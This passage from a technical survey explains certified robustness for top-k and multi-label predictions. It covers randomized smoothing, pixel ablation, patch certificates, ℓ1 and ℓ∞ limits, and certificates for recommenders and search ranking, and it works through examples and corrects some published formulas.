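The median for all pictures is much lower because it counts a wrongly labelled picture as worse than any certificate. Among correctly labelled pictures, the median is close to the ceiling, so the votes must be nearly unanimous for at least half of them. A better base classifier could hardly enlarge the certificates of those pictures, but reporting more labels could, since the ceiling rises with k.

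The certificates may understate the true robustness. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified robustness to changes in a median of eight pixels, but a gradient-free attack had to change a median of 31 to succeed.

Text has far fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than a photograph has pixels, so the ceiling on certifiable changes is lower. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies the same bound to language models, for the top label only. If we keep 20 of a prompt's 100 tokens and an attacker changes five, ψ is 0.68. This is above the limit of one half for k = 1, so no certificate is possible, but below the limit of three quarters for k = 3. The paper also concludes that a model reading the whole prompt has no certified robustness. This certificate does fail in that case because ψ is 1, but another method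 might still certify such a model.

### Rounding the bounds

Each label probability is a whole number of copies divided by C(d, e). Jia, Wang and colleagues therefore tighten the bounds by rounding the target's lower bound up to the next multiple of 1/C(d, e) and the competitors' upper bounds down to the previous one.

If a picture has six pixels and we keep two, there are 15 possible copies. A lower bound of 0.41 means that the target gets at least 6.15 of them. Since the count must be a whole number, it gets at least seven, which raises the bound to 0.467. On ImageNet, the number of possible copies, C(d, e), has more than 2,100 digits, so rounding has no visible effect. Jia, Wang and colleagues found negligible differences from Levine and Feizi's top-1 certificate on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Rounding helps noticeably only when there are so few possible copies that we could classify them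 all instead of sampling.

### The one-pixel gap

For k = 1, Jia, Wang and colleagues prove that the radius r_l is tight under conditions on the bounds similar to those for Gaussian noise. If the attacker changes r_l + 1 pixels, there is a base classifier consistent with the bounds for which the target is no longer strictly first. For larger k, they prove the corresponding result only when the attacker changes at least r_l + 2 pixels, so they call the radius "almost tight".

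The sliding argument for Gaussian noise fails here because ablated copies are discrete, so we cannot split one copy between two labels. Suppose there are 100 possible copies, and two competitors can share 45 of them after the attack. The average is 22.5, so the most even split is 22 and 23. The proof uses only the fact that each competitor gets at least 21.5 copies, which is one less than the average. If the target still has 22 copies, this bound is not enough to show that it has lost its place. Changing one more pixel makes up for the missing copy.

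A small addition that is not in their paper closes the gap. The target also has a whole number of copies. With r_l + 1 changed pixels, that number is at most the average, so it is at most the average rounded down. The construction can give each competitor in S_t at least that many copies, and the stronger competitors already have at least the average. In the example, the target has at most 22 copies and both competitors have at least 22. The target therefore loses its place or ties for it. The theorem also establishes only this much for k = 1.

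In the beagle example, changing 11 pixels can lower "beagle" to 0.201 and raise both "foxhound" and "bloodhound" to 0.224, and "basset" is already ahead of "beagle". The gap is too wide for rounding to matter, so no proof that uses only the label probabilities could extend the radius from 10 pixels to 11.

### Results at five changed pixels

Jia, Wang and colleagues tested 500 pictures from each dataset, with 100,000 copies per picture and α = 0.001. They kept 50 of the 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The certified accuracies when an attacker changes five pixels are:

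| k | Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian noise, converted from ℓ2 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | Random replacement (Lee and colleagues) | 0% | 7.0% |
| 1 | Ablation with BinoCP | 61.0% | 58.6% |
| 1 | Ablation with SimuEM | 63.6% | 60.8% |
| 3 | Gaussian noise, converted from ℓ2 | 0.4% | 9.0% |
| 3 | Ablation with SimuEM | 78.0% | 69.2% |

The converted figures for k = 3 use the Gaussian certificate of Jia and colleagues. Jia, Wang and colleagues tried five noise levels, up to σ = 1.0, and took the best result for each number of pixels.

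The zeros for converted top-1 certificates follow from the sample size. At σ = 1.0, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.8, short of the 3.87 needed for five pixels. For k = 3 the largest possible radius is 4.3, so some pictures can pass, but only if the target gets more than 99.9% of the votes. Under ablation with k = 3, a probability of 35% is enough to certify the target against five changed pixels, even if nothing is known about its competitors. A larger σ might have improved the converted results, but it usually lowers accuracy.

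Levine and Feizi considered bounding each label's probability separately, but warned that this could increase the estimation error when there are many classes. SimuEM nevertheless raised certified top-1 accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. BinoCP certifies a picture against five changed pixels only if the lower bound on the target's probability is above 59.6%. SimuEM can also certify a picture when that lower bound is 59.6% or less, if it is at least 19.2 percentage points above the runner-up's upper bound.

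On ImageNet, certified top-3 accuracy falls from 74.0% for one changed pixel to 69.2% for five. This small drop is consistent with the nearly unanimous votes that Levine and Feizi's figures imply, since five pixels is far below the maximum that can be certified for such images.

The method also works for data other than images. Jia, Wang and colleagues applied it to ModelNet40, a dataset of 3D shapes made of points, and kept 16 points per copy. With 50 changed points, certified accuracy was 57.0% for the top label and 77.5% for the top three.

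### Fixed sets of pixels

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) replace the random copies with a fixed ensemble. They divide the pixels into T separate sets and train a small network on each. A changed pixel can alter only one network's vote, so r changed pixels can alter at most r of the T votes. The top-k condition is therefore the same as for ablation, with r/T in place of ψ(r).

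If 100 networks voted in the beagle photograph's proportions, the condition would be r/100 < 0.183, which allows 18 changed pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd find this number by moving votes one at a time from the target to whichever label is in place k + 1, until the target drops out of the top k. They prove that this is the attacker's best strategy and note that the same procedure works for other defences that count independent votes.

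Each of the 100 networks would see about 502 pixels. Ablation that kept 502 pixels would certify 20 changed pixels from the same vote shares, so ablation has a slight advantage under the counting argument. But the ensemble has no sampling error, and each of its networks can specialize in one evenly spaced set of pixels. Its guarantee also holds if the attacker changes the same pixels in the training pictures.

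On CIFAR-10, their median certificate for the top label was 13 pixels, compared with 10 for ablation. Accuracy without an attack was slightly lower, at 62.4% compared with 64.7%, but certifying a picture took 7 milliseconds instead of 5.4 seconds. They did not test ImageNet, and their main experiments cover only the top label.

### Patches

If the changed pixels must all lie inside one square, the certificate can hold against far more of them. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) certifies top-k predictions against such patches. Its method, CostCert, shows the base classifier one 19-pixel-wide vertical band of the image at a time and counts the votes over every band position. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 50 bands, so the attacker controls at most 50 votes.

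Earlier top-k certificates for patches compared the target with one competitor at a time, and each comparison gave that competitor all the attacker's votes. Zhou and colleagues show why this is too conservative with an example of 17 votes, nine for "panda" and four each for "dog" and "cat". A patch covers three of the votes for "panda", which leaves six. Either competitor could rise to seven, so the separate comparisons cannot certify that "panda" stays in the top two. But pushing "panda" out would require raising both competitors to at least six, which takes four votes, and the attacker has only three. "Panda" therefore stays in the top two for this patch position, and CostCert repeats the check for every other position. This is the same joint bound on S_t, expressed in vote counts.

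On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of certificate using the same classifier and the same votes. With a patch of 39 × 39 pixels, certified top-5 accuracy was 47.2% with separate comparisons and 64.0% with CostCert. For k = 1 both gave 37.0%, because there is only one competitor to raise. PatchGuard, an earlier method that also discards suspicious votes, reached 58.3% for k = 5.

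Zhou and colleagues leave the ablation certificate out of their comparison because, they write, it can only defend against up to five changed pixels. But five is only the largest number in the main tables of Jia, Wang and colleagues. The limit for k = 3 on ImageNet is 68 pixels, which would still cover only an 8 × 8 patch.

A patch certificate may fail if the attacker uses a different shape. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared methods on CIFAR-10 for rectangles of 24 pixels. The certified accuracy of one patch defence ranged from 72.7% to zero, depending on the rectangle's proportions. Ablation certified 37.3% and their own ensemble certified 41.6% for any arrangement of the 24 pixels, even scattered across the picture.

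## Attacks bounded in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms

Jia and colleagues left it to future work to find the tight top-k radius against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and the noise that gives the largest radius. Cohen and colleagues had already suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. None of the papers discussed here proves a tight top-k radius for either norm, though such a proof may exist elsewhere. We derived the top-k formulas below from published results for the top label.

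With Gaussian noise, no certificate can cover a perturbation whose ℓ2 length exceeds R_l (Jia and colleagues, Theorem 2). An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of r can reach an ℓ2 length of at most r, by putting the whole change into one pixel value, so the tight ℓ1 radius is also R_l. With an ℓ∞ limit of r, the attacker can change all d values by r, which gives an ℓ2 length of r√d, so the tight ℓ∞ radius is R_l/√d. A different noise distribution might give larger radii.

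### Replacing the Gaussian bounds

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, describe any noise by its growth function. Write G(p, r) for the largest probability that a set of noisy copies can have after an attack of size r, if it had probability p before. The smallest is 1 − G(1 − p, r), because whatever a set loses, the rest of the space gains. The averaging over t competitors does not depend on the noise, so the target stays in the top-k set if

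1 − G(1 − p_l, r) > min over t = 1, …, k of [ G(p_{S_t}, r) / t ].

For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 attacks, G(p, r) is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), which gives the earlier equation.

As before, a top-k certificate also holds if the left-hand side stays above 1/(k + 1), so some top-1 results are easy to reuse. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* calculates the lowest probability a yes-or-no decision can have when an attacker changes both an image and its accompanying text. Setting its adjustable decision threshold to 1/(k + 1) would give a top-k certificate against the same combined attack.

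The Gaussian bounds can fail even with Gaussian noise if the system discards some noisy copies before the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives the example of a label that gets 90% of the surviving votes when only 10% of the copies survive. The bounds apply to the probability that a copy survives and gets this label, which is 0.09. Using 0.9 instead can produce a false certificate. The paper's corrected radius is for the top label, but discarding copies does not change the order of the labels, so the top-k equation also works with these smaller probabilities.

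Tightness does not carry over in the same way. It requires a worst-case base classifier built for the particular noise.

### Uniform noise against ℓ1 attacks

Suppose we add noise drawn uniformly from [−λ, λ] to each pixel value. The noisy copies then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, centred on the picture. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, compare this cube with the one around the perturbed picture. The density is the same in both, so a region where they overlap keeps its probability. A label can lose votes only in the part of the old cube outside the new one, and gain them only in the part of the new cube outside the old one. Each of these parts has probability

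1 − (1 − |δ_1|/(2λ)) × … × (1 − |δ_d|/(2λ)) ≤ r/(2λ),

where r is the ℓ1 length of δ. The two sides are equal when the attacker changes a single value.

This is the same kind of bound as for randomized ablation, with r/(2λ) in place of ψ(r). The target therefore stays in the top-k set for every r below

R = 2λ × max over t = 1, …, k of [ (t·p_l − p_{S_t}) / (t + 1) ].

For k = 1, this radius is λ(p_A − p_B). If we know only the winner's probability, it becomes λ(2p_A − 1), the radius that Lee and colleagues give.

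Assuming the usual label probabilities for the beagle photograph and k = 3, the largest term is again 0.183, from "foxhound" and "bloodhound", so the radius is 0.367λ. With λ = 1, the attacker can change one value by 93 brightness levels, or 93 values by one level each, without pushing "beagle" out of the top three. The top-1 radius is 0.10λ, and using the probability of "beagle" alone gives a top-3 radius of 0.30λ.

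The top-k radius is tight if the target and its k strongest competitors have a total probability of at most 1. Suppose the attacker changes one value by 0.38λ, so r/(2λ) = 0.19. In the worst case, "beagle" occupies the whole slab that the cube leaves behind, and its probability falls from 0.40 to 0.21. The new slab on the other side had no probability before the attack, so the base classifier can assign any labels there without changing the original votes. If 0.12 of the total probability goes to "bloodhound" and 0.07 to "foxhound", both rise to 0.22. "Basset" already has 0.30, so "beagle" drops to fourth place.

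In the general proof, we give the new slab's probability to the weakest of the k competitors until its probability matches the next weakest's, then raise those two together, and so on. The weakest competitor's final probability is the smallest of the averages (p_{S_t} + r/(2λ))/t, which is the bound that the certificate uses.

For radii above 1, the limits on pixel values allow somewhat tighter certificates. A value between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, so an attack of length 4 must change at least four values. With λ = 6, such an attack displaces at most 29% of the cube, while the formula allows for 33%. Voráček and Hein used such limits to improve ℓ1 certificates in 2023.

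### Exact probabilities without sampling

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) removes the sampling error. For each pixel value, it chooses a splitting point s uniformly between 0 and 2λ. When λ is at least 0.5, there are two cases. If s is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the midpoint of the piece containing the pixel value replaces that value. If s is 1 or more, the value becomes 0.5, which reveals nothing about the original.

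Changing a value by |δ_i| affects the result only if the splitting point s falls between the old and new values, which has probability at most |δ_i|/(2λ). Summing over all values gives r/(2λ) again. This bound holds even if the splitting points depend on each other, so Levine and Feizi derive all of them from one random number plus fixed offsets. A picture with 255 steps between black and white then has only 2λ × 255 possible copies, or 510 for λ = 1, and the network can classify every one.

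This shortcut does not work with ordinary uniform noise. If two pixel values received the same noise, their difference would stay the same, and a base classifier's label could change abruptly with that difference.

The top-k formula applies directly to the deterministic version, because a copy that the attack doesn't change gets the same label. The probabilities are exact, so the certificate needs neither SimuEM nor an error probability α. The published experiments cover only the top label. In them, the method certified 36% of CIFAR-10 pictures at ℓ1 radius 4.0, compared with 27% for sampled uniform noise. At the highest noise level, it took 0.41 seconds per picture instead of 13.44.

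### Which noise is best against ℓ1 attacks

Lee and colleagues considered uniform noise inadequate because its top-1 radius can never exceed λ. A year later, Yang and colleagues found that it gave the best ℓ1 certificates of any noise they tried. They compared it with Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, and chose the best noise level for each radius. The certified top-1 accuracies on ImageNet were:

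| ℓ1 radius | Laplace noise | Uniform noise | Uniform noise with stability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 42% | 48% |
| 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 39% |

Stability training rewards the network for giving similar outputs on clean and noisy copies.

Large radii need a very large λ, yet the pictures remain partly recognizable. Levine and Feizi explain that a noisy value between 1 − λ and λ carries no information, because it could have come from any original value. At a standard deviation of 3.5, 92% of values fall in this range. The other 8% carry information, much as the kept pixels do under ablation, and a CIFAR-10 network still labelled 53% of clean pictures correctly.

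Yang and colleagues also have a theoretical reason for preferring a cube. When noise fills a shape evenly, a small shift moves part of the shape outside its original boundary. The volume of that part is the length of the shift times the area of the shape's shadow in that direction. The best shape, which they call a Wulff crystal, has small shadows in every direction that the attacker can use. It is a cube for ℓ1 attacks and a ball for ℓ2 attacks. Their extension of this result to noise of uneven density covers labels with only slightly more than half the votes.

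A label in the top k often has much less than half, and the best noise can then be different. For independent noise on each value with a log-concave density, which includes uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, their method gives G(p, r) = F(F⁻¹(p) + r) against ℓ1 attacks, where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise on one value. Putting this into the top-k condition gives the following radii for "beagle", if all three kinds of noise have standard deviation σ and produce the same label probabilities:

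| k | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17σ | 0.14σ | 0.10σ |
| 2 | 0.43σ | 0.39σ | 0.35σ |
| 3 | 0.64σ | 0.52σ | 0.49σ |
| 4 | 0.81σ | 1.04σ | 1.30σ |

For k = 4, where the attacker has to raise a label with at most 1% of the votes, the order is reversed. Uniform noise limits how many percentage points a label can gain, and the limit is the same whether the label starts at 1% or 30%. Laplace noise limits the factor by which a small probability can grow, so a perturbation that can raise 10% to 20% can raise 1% only to 2%.

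The assumption of equal label probabilities is plausible. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, found on CIFAR-10 that, at a fixed σ, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on how often the base classifier gave the correct label. But developers can choose a different σ for each type of noise, and none of these papers compares certified top-k accuracy across types. For k = 1, uniform noise clearly outperformed Laplace noise with the best choice of σ. That may not hold for k = 5 on ImageNet, where the fifth competitor often has few votes.

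More recently, Lin and colleagues reported a certified top-1 accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ1 radius 3.0 with Laplace noise, compared with 29.2% for sampled uniform noise. The difference may not be due to the noise, because their certificates also rely on an approximation of the network.

### Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d

For ℓ∞ attacks, the standard method is to certify an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and divide it by √d. On a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388. The top-three ℓ2 radius of 0.260 for "beagle" becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00067, about a sixth of one brightness level per value.

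Covering the commonly studied ℓ∞ attacks of 8 levels would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With the same label probabilities, σ would have to be about 23, on a scale where the full range from black to white is 1. The same ℓ∞ attacks require a smaller ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ attack of two levels on that dataset, so the certified top-3 accuracy of 67.2% that Jia and colleagues reported also holds against those attacks.

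Uniform noise is far worse in this norm. When the attacker changes every value by r, the part of the cube left behind has probability 1 − (1 − r/(2λ))^d. If M is the largest of the terms (t·p_l − p_{S_t})/(t + 1), the top-k radius is

2λ( 1 − (1 − M)^(1/d) ).

This radius is also tight, by the pouring argument, under the same condition on the total probability. For k = 1 and a known winning probability, it reduces to the ℓ∞ radius of Lee and colleagues. For "beagle" at σ = 0.5, the radius is only 0.0006 brightness levels, nearly 300 times smaller than with Gaussian noise. The radius is this small because, in 150,528 dimensions, even a tiny diagonal shift moves much of the cube outside its original position.

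### Limits on any noise

Three papers from 2020 show that no other noise can do much better against ℓ∞ attacks on large images. Their results cover different types of noise.

Kumar and colleagues assume symmetric noise, drawn independently for each value. Consider a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all d values. The noise in that sum has standard deviation σ√d, and raising every value by r moves the sum by rd, which is r√d/σ standard deviations. The attacker therefore gains a factor of √d whatever the shape of the noise. For a winner with at least half the votes, the resulting limit on the ℓ∞ radius is

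σ/(2√(2d)) × ( 1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B ).

For the cat photograph, with label probabilities of 80% for "tabby" and 10% for the runner-up and σ = 0.5, the Gaussian certificate covers changes of up to 0.35 brightness levels per value. No independent noise with the same σ and label probabilities could certify more than 0.63 levels.

The same idea limits top-k certificates, including those for targets with less than half the votes. For a fixed noise distribution, the sum becomes nearly Gaussian as d grows. We can then arrange the target and its competitors in slabs along the sum, as in the tightness proof for Gaussian noise. In the limit, no independent noise with standard deviation σ gives a top-k radius larger than the Gaussian value R_l/√d for the same label probabilities.

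*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) also allows noise that is correlated between pixels. It requires that, for every base classifier, a class that leads by more than Δ remains the winner within an ℓ∞ distance r. The noise distributions around the original and perturbed images must then overlap so much that no event's probability differs between them by more than Δ.

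In one dimension, this means that no interval as long as the shift can contain more than Δ of the noise, so the noise has to spread out. A picture has at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions in which an ℓ∞ attacker can move a distance of about r√d, and the noise has to spread out in all of them. It follows that the average squared noise per value is at least

r²d(1 − Δ)/(800Δ²).

The required standard deviation thus grows with √d, as it does when we convert a Gaussian radius. Blum and colleagues conclude that the conversion is almost optimal, which is true of the growth with d, but the constant in their bound is loose. For attacks of 8 levels on ImageNet and a lead of one half, the bound requires typical noise of 0.61 times the full brightness range, while Gaussian noise needs a σ of about 18 times that range. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out correlated noise up to 30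 times smaller than the Gaussian noise.

Yang and colleagues let the noise distribution depend on the picture. They assume only that a probability somewhat above one half stays above one half for nearby pictures, and that some base classifier can still tell distant pictures apart after smoothing. The ℓ∞ radius is then at most a constant times 1/√d, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii cannot grow with d. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for ImageNet.

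### Whether reporting more labels helps

Yang and colleagues prove their result for two labels and say it is unclear whether an equally strong limit holds for more labels. Blum and colleagues cite the top-k certificate but study only the top label. A modified overlap argument covers larger k.

Suppose that some region contains a noisy copy of the original picture with probability at least 0.8, and one of the perturbed picture with probability at most 0.2. "Beagle", with 40% of the votes on the original picture, fits inside that region. After the attack, "beagle" then has at most 0.2 of the votes, and if three competitors share the rest equally, each has at least 0.267. The certificate from the target's probability alone therefore cannot cover this attack. In general, if the target fits inside the region, such a certificate fails when a noisy copy of the perturbed picture falls in the region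 with probability below 1/(k + 1).

A longer list lowers this threshold, so the certificate can hold with less overlap. But if the noise level stays fixed while d grows, the overlap under an ℓ∞ attack of fixed size eventually falls below any such threshold, even if the competitors' probabilities are known. When the overlap is nearly gone, the original votes barely constrain the base classifier's output on almost all noisy copies of the perturbed picture. It could output any k competitors there, as long as each originally had some votes. A larger k can therefore enlarge the ℓ∞ radius on a given picture, but cannot stop it from shrinking as 1/√d.

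### Using more than the label probabilities

The limits do not apply to certificates that use extra information, such as votes under several kinds of noise or the Lipschitz constant that Delattre and colleagues use. Ettedgui and colleagues therefore regard the limits as a by-product of current certification methods. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that measures many more properties of the base classifier but was about 100 times slower.

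Another approach reduces the image's dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects the image onto a smaller space, which removes features that matter little for classification but could be exploited by an attacker. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and proves an ℓ2 radius for the full image.

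Projecting inputs to fewer dimensions does not automatically help against ℓ∞ attacks. Adding r to every pixel value is a perturbation of ℓ2 length r√d, and a projection that preserves overall brightness preserves all of it. To help, the projection would have to discard such directions while keeping the information the classifier uses. None of these papers tests this, or any of the other ways around the limits, for top-k predictions under ℓ∞ attacks.

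## Images with several correct labels

A photograph of a person, a dog and a bicycle has three correct labels. If a system reports three labels for it, we want to know how many of the correct ones an attacker cannot remove from the list. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) calls this number the certified intersection size.

### Why separate certificates guarantee too little

Suppose the base classifier still outputs one label per noisy copy: "person" 30% of the time, "dog" and "bicycle" 25% each, "motorbike" 8%, "car" 6% and "chair" 4%. The remaining 2% is spread across other labels.

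We could certify each correct label with the single-label equation, which counts the other two correct labels as competitors. For k = 3, the radius is 0.440σ for "person" and 0.365σ for each of "dog" and "bicycle". A distance of 0.5σ exceeds all three radii, so the certificates don't guarantee that any correct label stays in the top 3 at that distance.

However, each certificate fails because of a different worst case. "Person" could fall to 15% while "motorbike" rises to 18%, but no attack of this size can lower all three correct labels that far. Together they have 80% of the votes, so by the half-space bound they keep at least 63%, and at least one of them keeps 21% or more. Three wrong labels would each need at least that much to push every correct label out of the top three, but "motorbike", "car" and "chair" can reach only 34% combined. At least one correct label therefore stays in the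 top three.

### The proof by contraposition

Suppose an image has d correct labels. To prove that at least e of them stay in the top k, Jia, Qu and Gong assume that fewer than e do and work out what follows.

1. If fewer than e correct labels remain, at least d − e + 1 of them are outside the top k, and at least k − e + 1 wrong labels are inside.
2. Every label inside is at least as probable as every label outside. The most probable of the excluded correct labels is therefore no more probable than the least probable of the wrong labels inside.
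3. If the bounds rule this out for every choice of these labels, at least e correct labels remain.

The attacker does best by pushing the least probable correct labels out of the top k and the most probable wrong ones into it. The proof therefore compares the e-th most probable correct label with the (k − e + 1)-th most probable wrong label. For e = 2 in the example, these are "dog" and "car".

As before, averages improve the bounds on the wrong labels. They also improve the bounds on the correct ones, because the largest probability in a group is at least the group's average.

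### Several labels per noisy copy

MultiGuard also allows the base classifier to output k′ labels for each noisy copy. The label probability p_i is then the probability that label i is among them, and the label probabilities sum to k′ instead of 1. The regions of different labels can overlap, so we can no longer treat a group of labels as a single label.

Jia, Qu and Gong extend the Neyman-Pearson lemma to cover this case. At each point, count how many labels from the group the base classifier outputs and divide by k′. This gives a fraction between 0 and 1, and the knapsack argument works for fractions too. The group's total after the attack is smallest when the fraction is 1 on the near half-space and 0 elsewhere. If the total was P before the attack, it is afterwards at least

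k′ Φ( Φ⁻¹(P/k′) − r/σ ),

and at most the same expression with a plus sign.

Write s = k − e + 1. Let p₍e₎ be the e-th largest probability among the correct labels and q₍s₎ the s-th largest among the wrong ones. Let A_u be the total for u correct labels, counting down from the e-th, and B_v the total for v wrong labels, counting up from the s-th. At least e correct labels stay in the top k if the larger of

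- Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₍e₎) − r/σ ) and
- the maximum over u = 1, …, d − e + 1 of (k′/u) Φ( Φ⁻¹(A_u/k′) − r/σ )

exceeds the smaller of

- Φ( Φ⁻¹(q₍s₎) + r/σ ) and
- the minimum over v = 1, …, s of (k′/v) Φ( Φ⁻¹(B_v/k′) + r/σ ).

The certified intersection size at radius r is the largest e that passes. For the example, with k′ = 1, this gives:

| Correct labels guaranteed in the top three | Radius from separate certificates | Radius from MultiGuard |
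|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 0.440σ | 0.878σ |
| at least 2 | 0.365σ | 0.540σ |
| all 3 | 0.365σ | 0.365σ |

The joint certificate does not identify which labels remain. At 0.5σ, we know two of the three labels stay on the list, but the missing one could be any of them.

When k′ = 1 and the image has one correct label, e and u can both only be 1, and the condition becomes the single-label equation of Jia and colleagues.

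For larger k′, the group bounds help only for groups of more than k′ labels. A base classifier that outputs three labels can give all of "person", "dog" and "bicycle" on the same copy, so these labels don't compete for space, and the bound on the strongest one alone is at least as good. (This follows from the convexity of the half-space bound; the paper does not discuss it.)

### Dividing the error probability

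Each label's count is still binomial, because a noisy copy either produces the label or does not. Jia, Qu and Gong therefore bound each label's probability separately at level α/c, as in SimuEM. They cap the total for any group of wrong labels at k′ minus the sum of the correct labels' lower bounds.

Their printed formula for the upper bound has a mistake. It gives the bound for one vote fewer than the label received, which is slightly too low, and it is undefined for a label with no votes. The formula in SimuEM is correct.

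The argument for k + 1 bounds also applies here, so the certificate needs only lower bounds for the d correct labels and upper bounds for the k truly strongest wrong ones. We can therefore use α/(d + k) for each bound instead of α/c. With 80 labels, three of them correct, and k = 10, we need 13 bounds instead of 80, which narrows the margins by about a tenth.

### Results on three datasets

Jia, Qu and Gong tested 500 images from each of three datasets, with σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and only 1,000 noisy copies per image. They trained the base classifiers on noisy images, which substantially improved the certificates.

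For each picture, certified precision is e/k, the guaranteed share of the reported labels that are correct. Certified recall is e/d, the guaranteed share of the correct labels that the system reports. The F1 score combines the two as 2e/(d + k). On VOC 2007, which has 20 labels, the averages at radius 0.5 with k′ = 1 and k = 3 were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate certificates (Jia and colleagues) | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
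| MultiGuard without group bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

Without the group bounds, MultiGuard does slightly worse than separate certificates, which already bound the competitors jointly. The two methods are identical for an image with one correct label, so the improvement comes entirely from images with several correct labels.

The precision looks low partly because many pictures have fewer than three correct labels. VOC pictures contain 2.5 objects on average, but some of these are of the same kind. The three scores together suggest about 1.4 different labels per picture, in which case even a perfect system would have a precision below 50% at k = 3.

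MS-COCO has 80 labels and NUS-WIDE has 81. For these datasets, Jia, Qu and Gong used k′ = 3 and k = 10. MultiGuard again outperformed separate certificates, though the paper plots these results without listing the numbers.

On all three datasets, a larger k′ improved the scores without an attack but made them fall faster as the radius grew. Jia, Qu and Gong explain that more outputs per copy make an attack easier. That is true for fixed label probabilities, but a larger k′ also raises the probabilities. If k′ = 2 doubled every probability in the example, all three radii would grow, to 0.92σ, 0.59σ and 0.50σ. The scores probably fall faster because many of the extra outputs are wrong labels, especially on pictures with only one correct label.

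### Several objects and one patch

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) uses a similar joint argument against patches. It predicts separately whether each label is present, so there is no top-k list. In the paper's example, a patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. Each label fails its own certificate, but a single patch cannot be in both places, so at least one of the three labels is still detected.

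Their procedure counts the vulnerable labels at every patch position and uses the highest count. This raised certified average precision (a summary of precision over all levels of recall) on MS-COCO from 41.8% to 44.9%, with patches covering about 2% of the image.

### Recommendations

A recommender system also has several correct answers for each user. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) certifies recommendations against an attacker who adds fake users with any ratings to the training data. It trains many recommenders, each on a random subset of users, and recommends the N items that the most recommenders choose. The certificate guarantees that at least r of the recommended items, or of the items a user is known to like, stay on the list. It compares the r-th strongest of these items with the (N − r + 1)-th strongest other item, as in MultiGuard.

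One of the datasets tested, MovieLens-100k, has 943 users, and each subset contains 200. A user gets recommendations only from the 21% of subsets that include that user. After an attacker adds one fake user, 4.5% of subsets contain both the real user and the fake one. If each recommender suggests one item, the attacker can give all 4.5% to a single item. Certifying items separately has to allow for that full 4.5% each time, so it can guarantee at most three items out of ten. But to replace the whole list, the attacker has to promote ten new items, which leaves an average of 0.45% for each.

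Jia, Liu and colleagues compared PORE with an earlier method that treats each item separately. On MovieLens-10M, a single fake user reduced the earlier method's certified scores to zero, while PORE still gave a guarantee. Without an attack, PORE's accuracy was close to that of an ordinary recommender. Its certificates cover all users at once, so each bound on MovieLens-100k has an error probability of about one in 1.6 billion.

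The guarantee disappears when a large share of users are fake. It also doesn't limit how many people see an item an attacker wants to promote, since that item may take one of the unprotected places.

### Search results

In search, an attacker usually edits a low-ranked document to get it into the top K. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) introduced CertDR, which averages a document's relevance score over random word substitutions and certifies that no document ranked below K can enter the top K. CertDR assumes that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker may use.

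*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption by masking random words instead. It reports certifying the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. RobustMask also lowered the success rate of one known attack from 57.4% to 16.7%.

The certified figure is doubtful because the theorem behind it is wrong as printed. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an edit can raise the average score by at most the share of masked copies that show a changed word. Liu and colleagues multiply this limit by 1/C(T, m), where T is the number of words in the document and m is the number left unmasked. Suppose an attacker replaces both words of a two-word document, and each copy leaves one word unmasked. Each copy's score could rise from 0 to 1, so the average could rise by 1, but the theorem limits the rise to one half.

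The correct limit is much less favourable. Passages in their main dataset average 58 words. If masking leaves six words and the attacker changes 17 (about 30% of the passage), 89% of the masked copies show at least one changed word. Certifying the top K would require a gap of up to 0.89 between the scores of the documents in places K and K + 1. The theorem multiplies this limit by the average score of the edited copies, which would reduce the required gap. But Liu and colleagues estimate this average by sampling and do not bound it for the worst edit.

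### The order of the labels

None of these certificates for search or recommendation covers the order within the list. Jia and colleagues left that problem to future work, as did the CertDR paper.

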